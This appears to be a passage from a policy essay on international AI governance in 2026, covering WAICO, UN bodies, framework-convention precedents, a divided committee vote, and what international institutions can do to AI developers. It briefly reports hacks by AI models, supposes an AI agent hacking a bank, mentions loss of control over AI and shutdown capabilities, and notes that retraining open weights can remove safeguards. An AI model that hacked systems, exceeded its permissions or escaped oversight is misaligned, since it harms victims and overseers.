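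Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international arrangements for AI. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each arrangement from 0 to 1 on how much it emphasises several principles, and then calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) – (rights + safety)

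WAICO scored +2, the UN's two bodies together scored 0 and the EU's AI Act scored –2. WAICO was the only organisation in the sample with both this orientation and membership open to any state, whatever its political system. Six of the eight Western-led arrangements scored zero on attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, which helps explain why WAICO attracted members so quickly.

The scores depend on how the researchers read each text, and for WAICO they had only a statement of intent. Guey and colleagues also counted how many of five features each arrangement had: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026 WAICO had one, the lowest score in the group, and nobody had said who would pay or who would decide. The signing has since given it an agreement and a list of members. The budget and voting rules matter more, because they will determine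 whether the other 37 members can outvote the host.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts | All UN member states | 38 founding countries |
| Main task | Review the evidence on AI | Look for common understandings | Widen access to AI and promote cooperation |
| Position in December 2026 | At work since February | One session held, the next in May 2027 | Ratified by China, not yet operating |
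| Power over AI companies | None | None | None announced |

### How a framework convention works

According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the annual debate in September 2026 raised AI, up from five in 2022. More than 20 countries and the European Union also signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for binding government oversight of frontier models instead of letting companies regulate themselves.

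Singapore signed it too, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further in a speech on 26 September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports the speech. He said governments should "explore all options, including the idea of" such a convention, which is weaker than the headline. He also suggested an international institution to set technical standards for AI, with the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's telephone and radio networks, as models.

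A framework convention is a treaty that governments negotiate in stages:

1. They agree on a goal and some general duties, such as sharing information and cooperating on research.
2. They set up a regular conference of members, a secretariat and often a scientific body.
3. The conference negotiates protocols, which are separate treaties with specific limits, deadlines or procedures.
4. Each country decides whether to ratify each protocol, and only those that do are bound by it.

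The method lets governments start before they agree on the difficult parts. A country that would refuse a limit today may accept a duty to report and discuss, and its officials then spend years studying the evidence and talking with their counterparts. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was added to a convention that had not required countries to cut any chemicals. But the time between the general promise and the first specific rules has varied widely.

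| Subject | Framework convention adopted | First protocol adopted | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 |
| Biological diversity | 1992 | 2000 | 2003 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 |

The table slightly overstates the delay for tobacco, because the tobacco convention already contained some specific duties, such as health warnings on packets. Even so, the ozone treaty was unusually fast. The climate treaty shows the risk that a major country will join a convention but not accept later limits. The United States joined the climate convention but never ratified its first protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, so the limits did not apply to what was then the world's largest source of greenhouse gases.

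The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose 150 countries joined a convention on AI and 90 of them later accepted a protocol that required independent tests before the largest training runs. If neither the United States nor China accepted it, the protocol would cover almost no frontier developers. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, both countries are critical to the norm. A convention would still give them a permanent forum for negotiation, which could be valuable later.

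One framework convention on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). It is a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI, and it does not limit what developers may train. Singapore's idea focuses on safety instead and is open to the whole UN, including countries that would never sign a treaty about democracy.

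### Bridgetown and the committee vote

Guterres took up the idea of a common framework at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the UN and the government of Barbados held on 23 November. He asked governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica (2026), it would cover:

- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards;
- common approaches to testing;
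- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for countries that can't do these things alone.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. That is very fast for a treaty. Governments negotiated the climate convention quickly, in about 15 months, while the Pandemic Agreement took more than three years and still lacks its annex. A year might be enough for a voluntary framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pushing for the framework.

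Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted something more concrete. Her interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that the right to stop using a product should be a condition of buying it. A country of fewer than 300,000 people can't easily impose such terms on a large company, but a group of small countries might if they bought AI services together, and they would not need a treaty to do so.

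The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, voted on a draft resolution about AI the day after the summit. Russia had introduced it. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and development, and it supports the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release. (EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Russian media were reporting the result before midnight in New York on the 24th. One of them, Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), counts 42 abstentions.)

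The objections were mostly about procedure and about who should steer the talks:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.
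- The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in writing the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

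The vote, with 79 countries in favour and 57 against, indicates how easily the UN's work on AI can become a contest over who sponsors it, since in February only two countries had opposed the panel itself. The result does not measure support for controlling AI. The text contained no limits that a supporter of regulation could vote for, and Norway voted no although it had led the call for binding oversight of frontier models two months earlier.

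The 79 votes came from about 41 percent of the UN's members, more than the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought might bring a norm to its tipping point. But the objectors included the United States, and a General Assembly resolution on this subject would not bind even the countries that voted for it.

### Whether governments can act now

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought in 2025 that the governance window for AI was not open and that most efforts to open it were wasted, though all this activity might suggest otherwise. *The Early Death of International AI Governance* compares AI with the naval arms race after the First World War. Four years of good arguments did not stop that race. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

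Leicht sees no similar change of interests over AI. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it needs little from a treaty. A treaty would also require both the United States and China to let outsiders examine models and training methods that they increasingly treat as strategic secrets. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. They might begin a negotiation worried about fake videos and jobs and finish it worried about weapons, and each change would reopen bargains that seemed settled. He says this kind of shift nearly killed the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer products.

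He therefore expects heads of government to make narrow agreements in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. His best example is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one danger from one country, and China and Russia supported it, though it did not last. Researchers can help by writing short, separable proposals now, in the language of ordinary security or labour policy, that leaders could adopt at a summit.

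Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in their Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, but put more weight on disaster. They think a financial collapse, a misused autonomous weapon or a loss of control over an AI system could make coordination possible where summits have failed. One of their precedents is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Governments adopted two conventions that September, one on early warning and one on assistance. They could move so quickly partly because the IAEA had existed for almost thirty years and already employed people who understood reactors.

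The paper recommends that governments prepare for AI in the same way, by drafting treaties and red lines in advance, giving their AI safety institutes authority to act in a crisis, building the technical means to shut models down, and setting up private channels between rivals. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that without this preparation a crisis will still lead to new rules, but the rules will probably be bad.

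The two arguments differ in that Leicht's naval example involved no disaster, only a race that had become too expensive. On his view, then, governments might agree in order to save money. That seems at least possible for AI, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last. But the companies mostly pay for this race themselves and expect to profit from it, whereas navies were purely an expense.

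Events since Leicht wrote have weakened part of his case. He complained that foreign ministries barely knew what was happening in AI, which is hard to maintain now that two-thirds of the delegations at the UN have raised the subject. He also predicted that a Chinese-led organisation without strong American support would probably fail, because countries would fear losing access to American chips and models. WAICO has 38 members, including some that want good relations with Washington. However, membership has required little of them so far, and a better test of the prediction will come when WAICO asks them for money or a decision the United States dislikes.

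Part of the industry has also changed its position. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government, whose consent matters most, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down before asking anyone to do so. This fits Leicht's advice, because reliable ways of checking what a rival is training would make any later agreement easier. But the letter does not show that the American government wants an agreement, and the United States opposed both the panel and the November draft.

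The summer's incidents also did not act as the crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. After the hacks by OpenAI's models, governments issued declarations and held a summit. The damage was probably too small to change what the US or Chinese government wanted.

Balakrishnan's position falls between the optimists' and Leicht's. He told the UN that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make. But he thought there was still time to build institutions, which he compared to the brakes that let a fast car be driven safely. He is right to separate building institutions from calling a halt. Individual companies have paused, but nobody has found a way to make them all stop together, and no government at the UN that autumn seriously proposed one. A body that collects accident reports or compares testing methods needs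 far less agreement, because it threatens nobody's lead.

Starting early carries some risk, because governments may treat a new body as a substitute for action, and officials may design it for problems that turn out to be minor. These risks seem small compared with the benefit of having trained staff and agreed definitions when a crisis comes. On the evidence of 2026, governments can set up advisory and technical institutions now but can't yet bind the leading developers. That probably won't change until the American and Chinese governments each fear the other's AI more without an agreement than with one. Garekar mentions early efforts by the two governments to arrange a dialogue on AI safety, which may matter more than anything in the General Assembly.

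### Spreading standards by sharing technology

A country can also influence how others use AI by supplying it, and poorer countries are looking for suppliers. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for training and equipment, but neither exists yet. WAICO promises wider access, and Chinese companies already publish the weights of strong models, which anyone can download and run.

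The developer's choices in training such a model affect which requests it refuses, which languages it handles well and how it describes disputed events. A ministry or start-up that builds a service on the model gets these behaviours by default. As more people use the model, programmers write more tools for it and more students learn on it, which makes it more attractive to the next user, as in Arthur's market.

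But anyone who has the weights can change them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that avoided questions about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square even when people ran it on their own machines. Within a month the American company Perplexity had published a retrained version that answered them. Similar retraining can remove a safeguard against misuse. Releasing open weights is therefore a good way to spread software formats and working habits but a poor way to spread rules that some users want to escape. It also can't spread a rule about the developer's conduct, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it, because nothing in the file obliges the person who downloads it to follow the same rule.

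Chips and data centres give a supplier more lasting influence, because it can attach conditions to access and withdraw it later. The managers of a regional pool could require a safety test for every model trained there. The United States attached similar conditions to the credit and fuel it offered Euratom. But suppliers have to want such conditions. The American government's rules of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, and the next administration dropped them within months. MITSMR Middle East reported in July 2026 that Washington had relaxed its restrictions for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. Using access this way influences foreign policy but doesn't change how anyone builds or tests AI.

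There is also some evidence that a country can get its AI technology from one place and its rules from another. Kazakhstan and Vietnam have both signed the WAICO agreement, and both passed AI laws in late 2025 that place stricter duties on riskier systems, much as the EU's AI Act does. These laws count against the assumption that a government which welcomes Chinese AI will also adopt Chinese rules. But two countries are a small sample, and they may not have copied the EU, since sorting products by risk is a common idea. There is no better evidence from WAICO yet because it has not started work.

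President Macron of France suggested a more forceful method in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a country's market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. His proposal resembles the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol, and it could reach developers whose own governments refuse to join a treaty. It would work only if large markets took part and were willing to go without the best models for a time, and signing the call does not commit anyone to this.

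### What these bodies can do to a developer

Suppose a company in California or Hangzhou discovers that its newest model can help design a dangerous virus, and releases it anyway. The UN panel can describe the danger in its next report, using published research, but it can't demand to examine the model. Governments can discuss the case at the Dialogue in May. The General Assembly can pass a resolution, but it wouldn't bind the company. WAICO might offer its members advice once it has staff.

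Only national authorities and the EU could do more, by fining the company, barring it from their markets or ordering it to stop. An international body could gain similar power if the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which dominate the supply of advanced chips, agreed to stop supplying developers who broke its rules. None of the three has given the UN any say over who may buy the chips, and none belongs to WAICO.
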